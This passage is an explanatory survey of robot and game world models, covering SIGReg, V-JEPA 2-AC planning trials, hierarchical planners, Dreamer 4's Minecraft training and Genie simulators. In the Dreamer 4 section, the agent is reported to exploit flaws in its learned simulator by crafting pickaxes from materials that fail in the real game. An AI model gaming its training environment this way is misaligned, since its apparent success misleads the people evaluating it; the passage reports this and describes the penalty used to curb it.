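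Their replacement is a penalty called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation). It takes a batch of representations, picks a random direction and measures how far along that direction each representation lies. That gives one number per representation, and a statistical test compares the spread of those numbers with a standard bell curve. SIGReg repeats this for many random directions and averages the results. If all the representations are identical, the numbers form a spike in every direction and the penalty is large. If the representations lie on a flat sheet, the spike appears in directions at right angles to the sheet. The full objective has two terms and one weight, λ, to tune:

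loss = prediction error + λ × SIGReg

A set of representations that passes the test in every direction forms an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with equal spread in all directions. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this shape is the best choice for someone who does not yet know which tasks the representations will be used for. In a stretched cloud, the representations barely differ in some directions, and some future task will depend on one of those directions.

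Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute this. They show that SIGReg does not produce an isotropic Gaussian in practice, and argue that it should not, because the prediction term makes a representation's length depend on its direction, while in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. Their looser penalty matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. These findings count against the claim that an isotropic Gaussian is optimal, but not against using SIGReg to prevent collapse.

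SIGReg also fails to prevent one kind of collapse that matters for robots. In videos from many different rooms, the background is the easiest thing to predict because it stays the same throughout a clip. An encoder can record which room it is and leave out the robot. Because the rooms differ, the representations are still well spread, and SIGReg does not penalize them. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) had this problem with real robot videos, and their planning score was zero until they added another loss term. The extra term trains the model to infer the robot's action from two successive representations, which it cannot do if they leave out the arm. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes the same failure and fix. Both results complicate the argument about leaves, because leaving out whatever is hard to predict is useful only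 if the important things are easy to predict, and a robot's arm is hard to predict for a model that doesn't use the robot's actions.

### From internet video to a robot arm

Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. In the first, they used the hidden-block objective to train an encoder of about 1 billion parameters on 22 million samples, mostly YouTube videos, totalling over 1 million hours. The trained model was good at recognising motion. On videos of people cooking, it also beat earlier systems at predicting what the cook would do one second later. The correct action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time (averaged over types of action), compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which used a language model with 8 billion parameters. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

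Videos of people show what tends to happen next, but not what will happen if a particular robot moves its hand to the left. In the second stage, the researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC (AC stands for "action-conditioned"). They used less than 62 hours of data, in four-second clips, from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. They included failed attempts and gave the model no information about the task or whether the attempt succeeded.

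Seven numbers describe the robot's hand in each frame: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. An action is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next. V-JEPA 2-AC takes the frames and actions so far and predicts the representation of the next frame. This makes it a function of the form sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), where the state s is about 360,000 numbers. The researchers also trained it to predict two steps ahead from its own output, to slow the build-up of errors in a rollout.

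As with LLMs, self-supervised training on a huge amount of internet data is followed by training on a much smaller amount of specialised data. This reduces the need for robot data, which is scarce, because the model only has to learn the effects of actions from the 62 hours. The researchers also connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model, and the combination answered questions about videos very well for its size.

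### Searching for the next movement

To give the robot a task, an operator shows it a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph into a representation, z_g, and the current camera image into another, z. For a sequence of T actions, the goal cost is the distance between the predicted final representation and the goal:

cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here s is the current position of the hand. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to look for the actions with the lowest cost. In the first round, it draws 800 random candidates from a bell curve centred on no movement. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the result of each one, and the planner ranks them by cost. It then calculates the average and spread of the best candidates, and draws the next 800 from a bell curve with that average and spread. After 10 rounds the candidates are close together, and the planner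 returns their average. The robot makes the first movement and then replans, as the cup robot did.

That amounts to 8,000 predictions for every action. They took 16 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, or about 2 milliseconds each.

In the runs with these timings, T was 1, so the planner compared single movements of up to about 13 centimetres and looked no further ahead. This works when every good movement makes the scene look more like the photograph, as in reaching for a point in space. On that task, the hand got to within 4 centimetres of its target. Assran and colleagues compare reaching to visual servoing, an established technique in which a robot steers by what its camera sees.

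### The robot trials

Meta's researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories, neither of which appears in the Droid data. They ran 10 trials of each task in each laboratory, varying details such as the object's location and the arm's starting position. They compared the model with Octo, a vision-language-action model that learns by imitating human operators. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million robot recordings, and Meta's researchers trained it further on all of Droid.

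| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials per figure, the lead over Octo in pick-and-place is too large to be luck, but the success rates are rough. The 80% for the cup is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%. The box results look odd because the robot succeeded far more often at pick-and-place, which requires grasping the box, than at grasping alone. The two tasks used different goal photographs, which may partly explain this.

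The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter video generator from Nvidia, after training it on the same robot data. Each prediction took about 0.3 seconds, so the researchers cut the search to 80 candidates per round, but choosing one action still took 4 minutes. At that speed, a pick-and-place attempt takes more than an hour, compared with about five minutes for V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos had a success rate of 80% on reaching, 0% on pick-and-place, and 20% on grasping the box. V-JEPA 2-AC also had a 20% success rate on grasping the box in that laboratory.

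*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC is roughly 15 times as fast as Cosmos. Per prediction, the advantage is closer to 150 times, because V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated ten times as many candidates in a fifteenth of the time. But Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and a team with more experience of it might have done better. According to the survey, a drawback of JEPAs is that their predictions are lists of numbers that people can't view as images. Inspecting a plan before the robot carries it out requires another model to turn those numbers into pictures.

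### Who did the planning?

For pick-and-place, the human operator divided the task into stages in advance by supplying three photographs: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The robot followed a fixed schedule, working towards the first photograph for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from researchers at Meta and several universities, shows how much this help mattered. Given only the final photograph, V-JEPA 2-AC failed all 100 pick-and-place trials, 50 with a cup and 50 with a box. For example, the cup might start to the gripper's right, while the final photograph shows it on the left of the table with the gripper beside it. The quickest way to make the scene look more like the photograph is to move the empty gripper left. But the robot must first move right to get the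 cup, which makes the match worse.

The researchers fixed this by adding a second, coarser world model, trained on stretches of up to four seconds. Each of its actions summarizes a whole series of movements in four numbers. The coarse model plans a route to the final photograph, and the first state on that route becomes the original model's goal, in place of the operator's extra photographs.

| System | Goal | Cup | Box |
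|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC alone | Final photograph | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with the coarse model | Final photograph | 70% | 60% |
| π0.5-DROID | Instruction in words | 68% | 36% |

The last row shows a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, which is a much stronger competitor than Octo. The two-level planner did about as well with the cup and better with the box, after training on about 77 times less data. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that prediction is an efficient way to learn physical skills. The comparison is uneven, though, because a photograph shows where the box should end up more exactly than a sentence can.

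Assran and colleagues list other limits of V-JEPA 2-AC that a second level does not remove. The model has to work out which way "left" is for the robot from an image that often doesn't show the robot's base. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Long plans are difficult because errors build up over a rollout and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The operator also has to supply a photograph of the goal before it has been achieved, which is awkward outside a laboratory.

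### Small models and a theory

Much of the work in 2026 went into making JEPA world models simpler. LeWorldModel, published in March by Maes and colleagues, has 15 million parameters and learns its encoder and predictor together, directly from pixels. Its training objective has only two terms, the prediction error and SIGReg, and it trains on one graphics card in a few hours. It represents an image with 192 numbers and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a comparable system built on a large pretrained encoder. It was competitive with that system in simulated tasks.

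LeWorldModel compared least favourably with its rivals on the simplest task, moving a dot between two rooms. The researchers suspect SIGReg is responsible, since it pushes the representations to spread over 192 dimensions when the dot's position needs only two. They also tested whether the model had learned any physics by measuring its prediction error during strange events. The error jumped when an object teleported and rose much less when an object changed colour, which is roughly the desired result.

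*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect good representations from this method. Suppose a few hidden variables, such as the positions of objects, determine what the camera sees. Klindt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a LeJEPA encoder recovers those variables up to a linear transformation, however complicated the images are. When that transformation is a rotation or reflection, distances between representations match distances between the real states, so it makes sense to minimise the distance to the goal.

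The theorem requires the hidden variables to follow a Gaussian distribution and to change by a rule that stays the same over time, with random noise added at each step. The proof shows that no other distribution gives the guarantee. A cup that slides smoothly across a table and then falls off the edge does not fit these conditions well. The theorem also covers pairs of observations without actions. As *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) points out, it does not establish that a model will correctly learn the effects of an agent's actions, which a planner needs. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include actions in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* and derive a bound that relates training error to how much worse the resulting plans are than the best possible ones.

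### What standard tests can miss

Another preprint from May was more cautious. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated tasks in which a researcher can change one thing at a time, such as an object's colour or size, the lighting, or the friction. They argue that such tests are needed because standard ones stay close to a model's training conditions. Under those conditions, a model can predict accurately and complete its tasks even if it misrepresents how its environment works. Such a model may be of little use for planning far ahead.

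The same team found that at least five recent projects had each written their own version of the cross-entropy search, with varying accuracy. Some published differences between world models may therefore come from the search code.

Replanning can hide mistakes as well. *Stuck in Place* (2026) cites an analysis in which frozen JEPA world models (ones that have stopped learning) ranked candidate actions wrongly, but frequent replanning masked the errors. A robot that takes a new picture after every movement can recover from a poor choice if the choice did no permanent damage. Clean test images can also hide weaknesses, as in the comparison of video encoders described earlier. With degraded images, V-JEPA 2.1 did far better than the alternatives, but its success rate still fell from near-complete to less than half.

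### A better cost, or better candidates

Part of the trouble comes from the goal cost, which is an untrained measure of the distance between two lists of numbers. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, note that this distance can have many local minima, where every small change makes the match worse although the goal is still far away. The empty gripper on the left of the table is in one of these minima. The group trained an encoder so that distance reflects how many steps the agent still needs. In a simulated maze, this raised the success rate to 63%, from 54% with the best standard JEPA.

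Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, identify another weakness. If a push might tip a cup to the left or to the right, a predictor that gives one answer will output something like the average of the two, which matches neither outcome. Their model learns to remove noise from representations of the future, given the robot's actions. To score an action, the planner adds noise to the goal and checks how well the model restores it. If the model restores it well, the goal is a likely result of that action. On a real arm, this method completed 85 of 100 trials, compared with 60 when the planner used the usual distance. It completed 94 when the researchers typed the instruction instead of supplying a photograph. Typed instructions remove the need for awkward goal photographs, at least for tasks like those in the model's training data.

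*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, October 2026) instead improves the candidate actions that the planner considers. It trains one small network of about 17 million parameters both to predict the next representation and to generate plausible actions, which the network learns from recordings. The planner starts from these actions rather than random movements, then adjusts each one in small steps that reduce the predicted distance to the goal.

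Compared with LeWorldModel, success in simulation rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, such as hanging up a tool. On four long-horizon tasks, where the goal was 100 simulation steps away instead of the standard test's 25, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, and planning was 32 times faster.

Much of the improvement probably comes from imitating the recordings, so better prediction may not be the main reason for these gains. On four of the simulated tasks, LeWAM's action generator succeeded 86.7% of the time without planning. Planning added 14.7 percentage points on a block-pushing task. Dreamer also relies on a learned policy, but trains it in imagination.

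On real robots, Fu and colleagues tested only the action generator. It completed 30 of 90 trials, while Diffusion Policy, a standard imitation method, completed 35 and π0.5 completed 26. The jump to 89.7% therefore applies only to planning in simulation, and there is no evidence of a similar jump on physical robots.

### The distance to LeCun's hierarchy

LeCun has long said that an agent needs to plan at several levels. He gave Lex Fridman the example of travelling from his office in New York to Paris. Nobody plans such a trip as a series of muscle movements. At the top level the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane, getting to the airport means going down to the street and finding a taxi, and so on down to standing up from a chair. Each level needs its own representation, with less detail and a longer view than the one below. (The hierarchy is one part of a larger agent design,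 which also includes a module for costs and guardrails.)

The two-level robot planner works at two time scales but uses only one kind of representation. H-JEPA, published in October 2026 by LeCun and colleagues at AMI Labs and elsewhere, is closer to the proposal. Each level has its own encoder and predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. The top level picks a route to the goal, and its predictions become sub-goals for the next level down.

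The best result came from a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Planning on three levels succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 18% for planning on one level, and used less computation. The higher levels kept the robot's place in the maze and dropped the positions of its legs, although nobody had specified which mattered. This is the kind of abstraction LeCun predicted. A hierarchy with a single shared representation succeeded only about half as often as the three-level planner.

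The abstraction appeared only where some things change much faster than others, as legs do compared with a position in a maze. In the manipulation tasks, the hand and the object move at similar speeds, and the higher levels discarded little information. Adding a fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%. On the block-pushing task, three levels did worse than one, probably because the recordings were too short to train them. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues only compared planned movements with human operators' movements in the Droid recordings. They name a test on a physical robot as a next step.

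The timescales are also far apart. Going from a quarter-second arm movement to a nine-hour journey takes 17 doublings, and a four-level H-JEPA has only three. Larger jumps between levels would reduce the number of levels needed, but each level would have to summarise more. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) tried a very large jump by planning in whole skills, such as stacking a block, that each covered 256 motor commands. In simulation, their planner solved over 90% of block-arranging tasks that needed up to six skills. Beyond six, the success rate fell because of the search through possible sequences, not the world model's predictions. People also had to divide the demonstrations into skills, label them and write rules for when each one applies, whereas in LeCun's proposal the machine would learn those units itself.

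## Dreamer 4: learning to act inside a learned simulation

V-JEPA 2-AC searches for 16 seconds before each movement, whereas agents in the Dreamer series practise in advance inside a world model and then act without searching. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used this method to train Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. It learned from recordings of people playing and had no access to the game until the test. It got a diamond in 7 of 1,000 attempts, the first time an agent trained only on recordings had done so.

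### A policy instead of a search

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the method as used in DreamerV3, the third version. It has three neural networks. The world model predicts the next state and the reward. The actor is the policy, which chooses an action in each state. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state. Training repeats this cycle:

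1. Take a state from the agent's recorded experience.
2. The actor chooses an action and the world model predicts the result. Repeating this gives a rollout, which is 16 steps long in DreamerV3.
3. Add up the predicted rewards, and use the critic's estimate for everything after the last step.
4. Adjust the actor so that it more often chooses actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate, and less often those that turned out worse.

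When the agent acts in the real environment, the actor chooses each action in a single pass, which matters because Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. At V-JEPA 2-AC's 16 seconds per action, that many actions would take more than four days.

The drawback is less flexibility. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that planning at the moment of action handles unfamiliar situations better. On navigation and manipulation tasks, its planner improved on the best learned policies and diffusion-based planners by 38.5%.

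### From PlaNet to DreamerV3

Danijar Hafner's first agent of this kind, PlaNet (2018), searched at every step, using its world model to compare possible actions, much as V-JEPA 2-AC does. The first Dreamer replaced the search with an actor trained in the world model's simulations, and the second version learned to play Atari games. DayDreamer applied the method to physical robots, and a video listed on Hafner's website shows one learning to walk in an hour.

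DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and did better than algorithms that specialists had tuned for particular tasks. It was also the first algorithm to learn to get diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or a hand-designed series of easier lessons. It played for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of game time. The researchers simplified the game by giving the agent images of only 64 by 64 pixels, showing its inventory as a list, and letting it craft an item with one command instead of dragging materials around a grid.

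DreamerV3 alternated between practising in imagination and playing the real game. If the world model was wrong, the next round of play usually produced data that corrected it. Hafner told the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL that this loop is hard to run on a robot. A humanoid with a half-trained policy will fall and break itself, and somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt. Dreamer 4 was an attempt to learn everything from a fixed set of recordings instead.

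### Three phases of training

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) divides training into three phases. The first produces the world model, which consists of a tokenizer and a dynamics model. The tokenizer compresses each video frame from about 690,000 colour values to 8,192 numbers. Unlike the encoder in V-JEPA 2, it has to reproduce pixels, because it learns by reconstructing frames after up to 90% of their patches are removed. The dynamics model then learns to predict the numbers for the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.

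The dynamics model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a clean frame remains. Different noise can lead to different frames, so the model can represent several possible futures. This is useful in Minecraft, where a player who turns around may find a river or a monster. But diffusion is slow. A standard design needed 64 steps per frame and produced 0.8 frames a second on one graphics processor. Hafner and Yan's team trained their model to take larger steps, each ending where two steps of half the size would, so it needs only four per frame. Together with a more efficient network, this raised the speed to 21 frames a second, slightly faster than the game itself.

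To slow the build-up of errors in a rollout, the researchers had the network predict the clean frame directly, whereas many diffusion models predict the direction from the noise to the frame. Hafner told TalkRL that he had played inside the model for 20 minutes and that it kept producing reasonable images.

The second phase turns the world model into an agent. The researchers added two small networks, a policy head and a reward head, which take as input the world model's internal activity and one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a stone pickaxe. The policy head learns to imitate the human players' actions, and the reward head learns to predict when a task has been completed.

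Two design choices keep the world model from becoming too optimistic about the agent's chances:

- The policy head can read the video representations, but the part that predicts video cannot read the task. Otherwise, the model might learn that iron ore tends to appear when the task is to mine iron ore, whatever the agent does.
- The policy head imitates only clips in which a player completes one of the tasks, while the video predictor trains on an ordinary mixture of play. If it saw mostly successful clips, it would predict success too often.

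The third phase is imagination training. Each rollout starts from a moment in the recordings. The policy head chooses an action, the world model generates the next frame, the reward head scores it, and the cycle repeats. The researchers froze the world model for this phase and trained only the policy head and a new value head, which serves as the critic.

### Reward, value and staying close to human play

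A player in the real game knows that the ore has been mined because it appears in the inventory, but in the learned simulation the reward head has to estimate from the generated frames whether this has happened.

The value head estimates the total future reward, counting later rewards for less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula for the target it learns from:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

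Here rₜ is the predicted reward at step t, v(sₜ₊₁) is the value head's estimate for the next state, and Rₜ₊₁ is the same calculation one step later. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to the value estimate. The discount γ, which is 0.997 in Dreamer 4, makes a reward worth slightly less for each step of delay.

Suppose the value head predicts a return of 0.4 from a state, and a rollout from that state earns 0.9. The advantage is the difference, +0.5, so training makes the action taken in that state more likely. If another rollout earns 0.1, the advantage is −0.3 and training makes its action less likely. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the advantage, not its size, so a task with large rewards cannot dominate training.

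With γ = 0.997, a reward loses half its value for every 230 steps of delay, or about 12 seconds of play. A diamond 24,000 steps away would be worth about 5 × 10⁻³² of its full value, far too little to learn from. This is a good reason to divide the search for a diamond into short tasks, each with its own reward.

The last part of the training objective is a penalty for straying from human-like behaviour. Before the third phase, the researchers saved a copy of the policy that imitates people, π₀. The improved policy π then minimises:

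loss = ½ × (average log π of worse-than-expected actions) − ½ × (average log π of better-than-expected actions) + 0.3 × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the new policy presses a key half the time. If the imitating policy would press it 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.51, but if it would press it 0.1% of the time, the divergence is 2.8. The penalty therefore lets the new policy improve on what people do, but strongly discourages habits they almost never show.

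Developers use the same kind of penalty when they train language models with human feedback. Dreamer 4 needs it because its world model learns little from the recordings about things that people never try. Hafner told TalkRL that the agent had crafted pickaxes in imagination from materials that don't work in the real game, an example of model exploitation. His team also let the agent play a little, recorded its mistakes and trained the world model on them. He said a much weaker penalty was enough after a few rounds. The team left those runs out of the paper.

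### Diamonds from recordings

The recordings came from OpenAI, which had paid contractors to play Minecraft for a 2022 project called VPT (Video PreTraining). Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap used 2,541 hours of video with the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes, and the agent started every episode in a new random world with an empty inventory. The agents saw the screen at normal resolution and had to craft items with the mouse, without DreamerV3's shortcuts.

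The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item. All the agents except Dreamer 4 learned only by imitation.

| Item | VPT | Imitation from scratch | Imitation starting from Gemma 3 | Imitation starting from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
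| Iron pickaxe | 0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 is the imitating agent after the third phase, so comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of imagination training. It made little difference to easy items, which the agent already obtained almost every time. It raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%, far more than chance would explain with 1,000 episodes per agent. Dreamer 4 was also faster, taking 13.3 minutes on average when it got an iron pickaxe, compared with 17.0 for the imitating agent.

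The diamond result is much less secure. Seven successes in 1,000 episodes are consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 290 episodes, usually with most of the hour left, but in nearly all of those it failed at the last stage, finding a diamond.

Earlier agents had found diamonds by playing the game. A later version of VPT needed 270,000 hours of web video and 194,000 hours of online practice. Dreamer 4 used neither, which is the basis for its developers' claim that it used "100× less data" than VPT's offline agent.

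### What the comparison with Gemma 3 shows

Gemma 3 is an open vision-language model from Google. The researchers turned it into a vision-language-action model by training it to imitate the players. Dreamer 4 made iron pickaxes in 29% of episodes and the Gemma agent in 11%, but Dreamer 4 had also practised in imagination, while the Gemma agent had no reinforcement learning. It is fairer to compare the Gemma agent with a version of Dreamer 4 that also only imitated, which scored 16.9% to Gemma's 11.2%. About a third of the gap therefore comes from starting with the world model, and two thirds from imagination training.

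The difference between 16.9% and 11.2% shows that learning to predict video of Minecraft is good preparation for playing Minecraft, but not that video pretraining is better than language pretraining in general. The world model had trained on all 2,541 hours of the game, including parts with nothing to do with diamonds, while the Gemma agent trained only on the relevant clips. Gemma's pretraining also helped a great deal, since the agent that started from scratch made an iron pickaxe in only 0.6% of episodes. Gemma 3 is a small model from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

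Human guidance made a bigger difference than either kind of pretraining. During the test, the agent received a fixed sequence of 25 task prompts, such as mine 10 logs, craft 20 planks, craft a crafting table, and place it. When Hafner and his co-authors trained agents without task prompts, imitation starting from the world model produced an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes, compared with 16.9% with prompts. That is a factor of about 170, while imagination training contributed a factor of 1.7.

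The rewards also depended on annotation. Unlike most video, OpenAI's recordings include labels for events such as mining a block or crafting a tool. The researchers used these labels to define the 20 tasks and train the reward head.

The experiment therefore tested how well an agent carries out steps that people have already worked out. A language model can learn the order of such steps from text, and an LLM could plausibly have written the list of prompts. Hafner and colleagues name language understanding and the automatic discovery of intermediate goals as directions for future work. The result supports LeCun's case for using learned simulation to teach skills that resemble physical ones, but it gives no reason to think that an agent can do without the knowledge LLMs get from text.

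The comparison between Dreamer 4 and VPT is also uneven, because VPT had no task prompts. But the unprompted agent that started from the world model still made a wooden pickaxe in 77.3% of episodes, while VPT never made one, so the gain in data efficiency is real.

### Learning the controls from 100 hours

A separate experiment may matter more for robots than the diamond result. Web video shows what happens but doesn't record which buttons people pressed or how they moved their muscles. The researchers tested how many action labels a world model needs, given plenty of unlabelled video. In each run, they trained the model on all 2,541 hours of video but hid most of the players' actions.

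They then gave each model some unseen video and the player's next actions, and compared its predictions with the real frames. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures the error pixel by pixel, and SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. On the scale below, 0% is the score of a model trained without any actions, and 100% is the score of a model trained with all of them.

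| Video with action labels | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 hours | 100% | 100% |

Action labels for 4% of the video were almost as good as labels for all of it. The model can learn most of what it needs, such as how blocks break and what happens to things that fall, from unlabeled video. It needs the labels mainly to connect each key press or mouse movement to effects it can already predict.

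The researchers also tested whether this connection carries over to new places. Besides its ordinary world of forests and oceans, Minecraft has the Nether, which is full of lava and red blocks, and the End, which has black towers on yellow ground. The model trained on video from all three worlds but on action labels only from the ordinary one. In the other two, it reached 76% of the PSNR and 80% of the SSIM of a model trained with all the action labels.

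If the same holds outside games, a developer could train a model on huge amounts of web video and then use a modest set of recordings to teach it to control a particular robot. V-JEPA 2's robot trials are evidence that something like this can work. Hafner went further on TalkRL, saying there is "basically nothing standing in the way" of using diverse web data.

This experiment is not enough to support that conclusion. All the unlabelled video came from the same game, with the same first-person view and controls. A robot learning from cooking videos would have to handle cuts, a moving camera, and human hands in place of its gripper. The test also covered only 16 frames at a time, or 0.8 seconds of play, while a useful rollout may need to stay accurate for much longer. The diamond agent was trained with all the action labels, so we don't know how well an agent would do after practising in a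 model trained with only 100 hours of them.

### A short memory and a single game

The world model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of video, though that is about six times as long as earlier Minecraft models managed. Hafner gives the example of a player who walks into a house, stays for 30 seconds and comes out to a different landscape. The model no longer has access to the frames that showed the original, so it generates a new one. The short memory may also help explain why the agent found few diamonds, since an agent searching underground benefits from remembering which tunnels it has already dug.

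Hafner and colleagues also tested the simulation by having a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person could complete 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. That earlier model tended to add large structures that the player had not built. In Dreamer 4's simulation, items in the inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time, which is a serious weakness in a game about collecting and combining items.

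The agent has played only Minecraft. The researchers also trained the world model on 180 hours of robot recordings, and a person could then steer the simulated robot arm to pick up objects or flip over a bowl. But they did not train a policy in that simulation or try one on a physical robot.

Engineers already train robots in simulators written by hand. Hafner argues for learned simulators because handwritten ones work well for a few simple shapes, but objects like keyboards and kitchen drawers are hard to simulate by hand in large numbers and variety. He expects models trained on video to cover that variety sooner.

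### Work since Dreamer 4

Researchers extended the Dreamer method in several directions in 2026, mostly on a small scale:

- Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) presents Dreamer-CDP, which learns its world model without reconstructing pixels. This brings it closer to a JEPA. Earlier attempts to drop reconstruction had consistently done worse on difficult benchmarks.
- *NashDreamer* (2026) adapts imagination training to two-player games with hidden information, such as card games. Its world model has to generate what each player would see, because players act on different information.
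- *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) covers actions with two parts, where the agent first picks a type of action and then sets its details, such as a direction or force. For each imagined state, it tries every type of action for one step to see which is best.

The last of these uses DreamerV3's world model unchanged except for how it encodes actions. Speed is a likely reason that researchers still build on DreamerV3. Hafner estimates that Dreamer 4's model is about 40 times slower, and he recommends the lighter DreamerV3 for simple tasks and for research that involves training many agents.

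Hafner has left Google DeepMind and now works on robots as chief executive of Embo, a San Francisco company founded in April 2026. Wilson Yan, who co-led Dreamer 4, is Embo's chief technology officer, according to 刘 (2026), in *英伟达投了！华人科学家造具身大脑，融资8亿元*. LeCun responded to the launch with an enthusiastic comment about world models for robots.

Embo (2026) announced on 23 November that it had raised $110 million. Its plan follows Dreamer 4's three phases on a larger scale: pretrain one model on internet video, fine-tune it on experience from the company's own humanoid robots, and then improve it by reinforcement learning in varied imagined scenarios. This would test whether the method also works with web video, a question the Minecraft experiments left open because they used game recordings. The announcement included no results from robots.

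## Genie 3 and other generative world simulators

Dreamer 4 practises inside a simulation of a single game, while a generative world simulator is meant to produce an explorable video environment for almost any scene a user describes. The best known is Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025. Genie 4 followed in October 2026. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, has built a driving simulator on Genie 3. The images are convincing, but there is much less public evidence about how accurate the physics is or how much agents learn from practising in these worlds.

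### Generating a world one frame at a time

An interactive video model generates each frame from the frames before it and the user's actions:

xₜ₊₁ ~ p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ, d)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the frames so far, a₁ to aₜ are the actions (such as pressing a key to turn left), and d is the text that describes the world. The sign ~ means the model draws the next frame at random from the probabilities on the right. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) points out that large language models use the same autoregressive mechanism, in which each output becomes part of the next input.

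Suppose a player in a generated garden looks at a tree, turns towards the house and turns back ten seconds later. An ordinary video game engine stores the tree's position and shape and draws it again. Some other methods build an explicit 3D model of the scene, which serves the same purpose. Genie 3 creates the world frame by frame without either kind of record, so it has to refer back to what it generated when the tree was last in view (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). At 24 frames a second, that was 240 frames ago, and the model has about 42 milliseconds to produce each new frame.

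An interactive model can't revise the beginning of a video to fit the end, as a model that generates the whole video at once can, because the player has already seen the beginning and hasn't yet chosen what to do next. Small inaccuracies therefore accumulate. LeCun described this problem with (1 − e)ⁿ, and it applies to Genie 3 at least as much as to a chatbot, which can go back and correct its answer.

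### How the first Genie found the controls

Web video doesn't come with the action labels that Dreamer 4 needed. Jake Bruce and colleagues at Google DeepMind had found a way to do without them in *Genie: Generative Interactive Environments* (2024), using 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. Their method works like this:

1. An encoder looks at the frames so far and the next frame, and has to choose one of eight codes.
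2. A decoder sees the frames so far and the code, but not the next frame, and tries to reconstruct the next frame.
3. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction more accurate.

A choice among eight codes carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. The encoder does best by using the code for whatever matters most and can't be predicted from the earlier frames. In a platform game, that is usually the player's action. One code comes to mean something like "move right" and another "jump", without anyone labelling the frames.

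A separate model then learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. When a person plays, they choose the code themselves, and the encoder is no longer needed.

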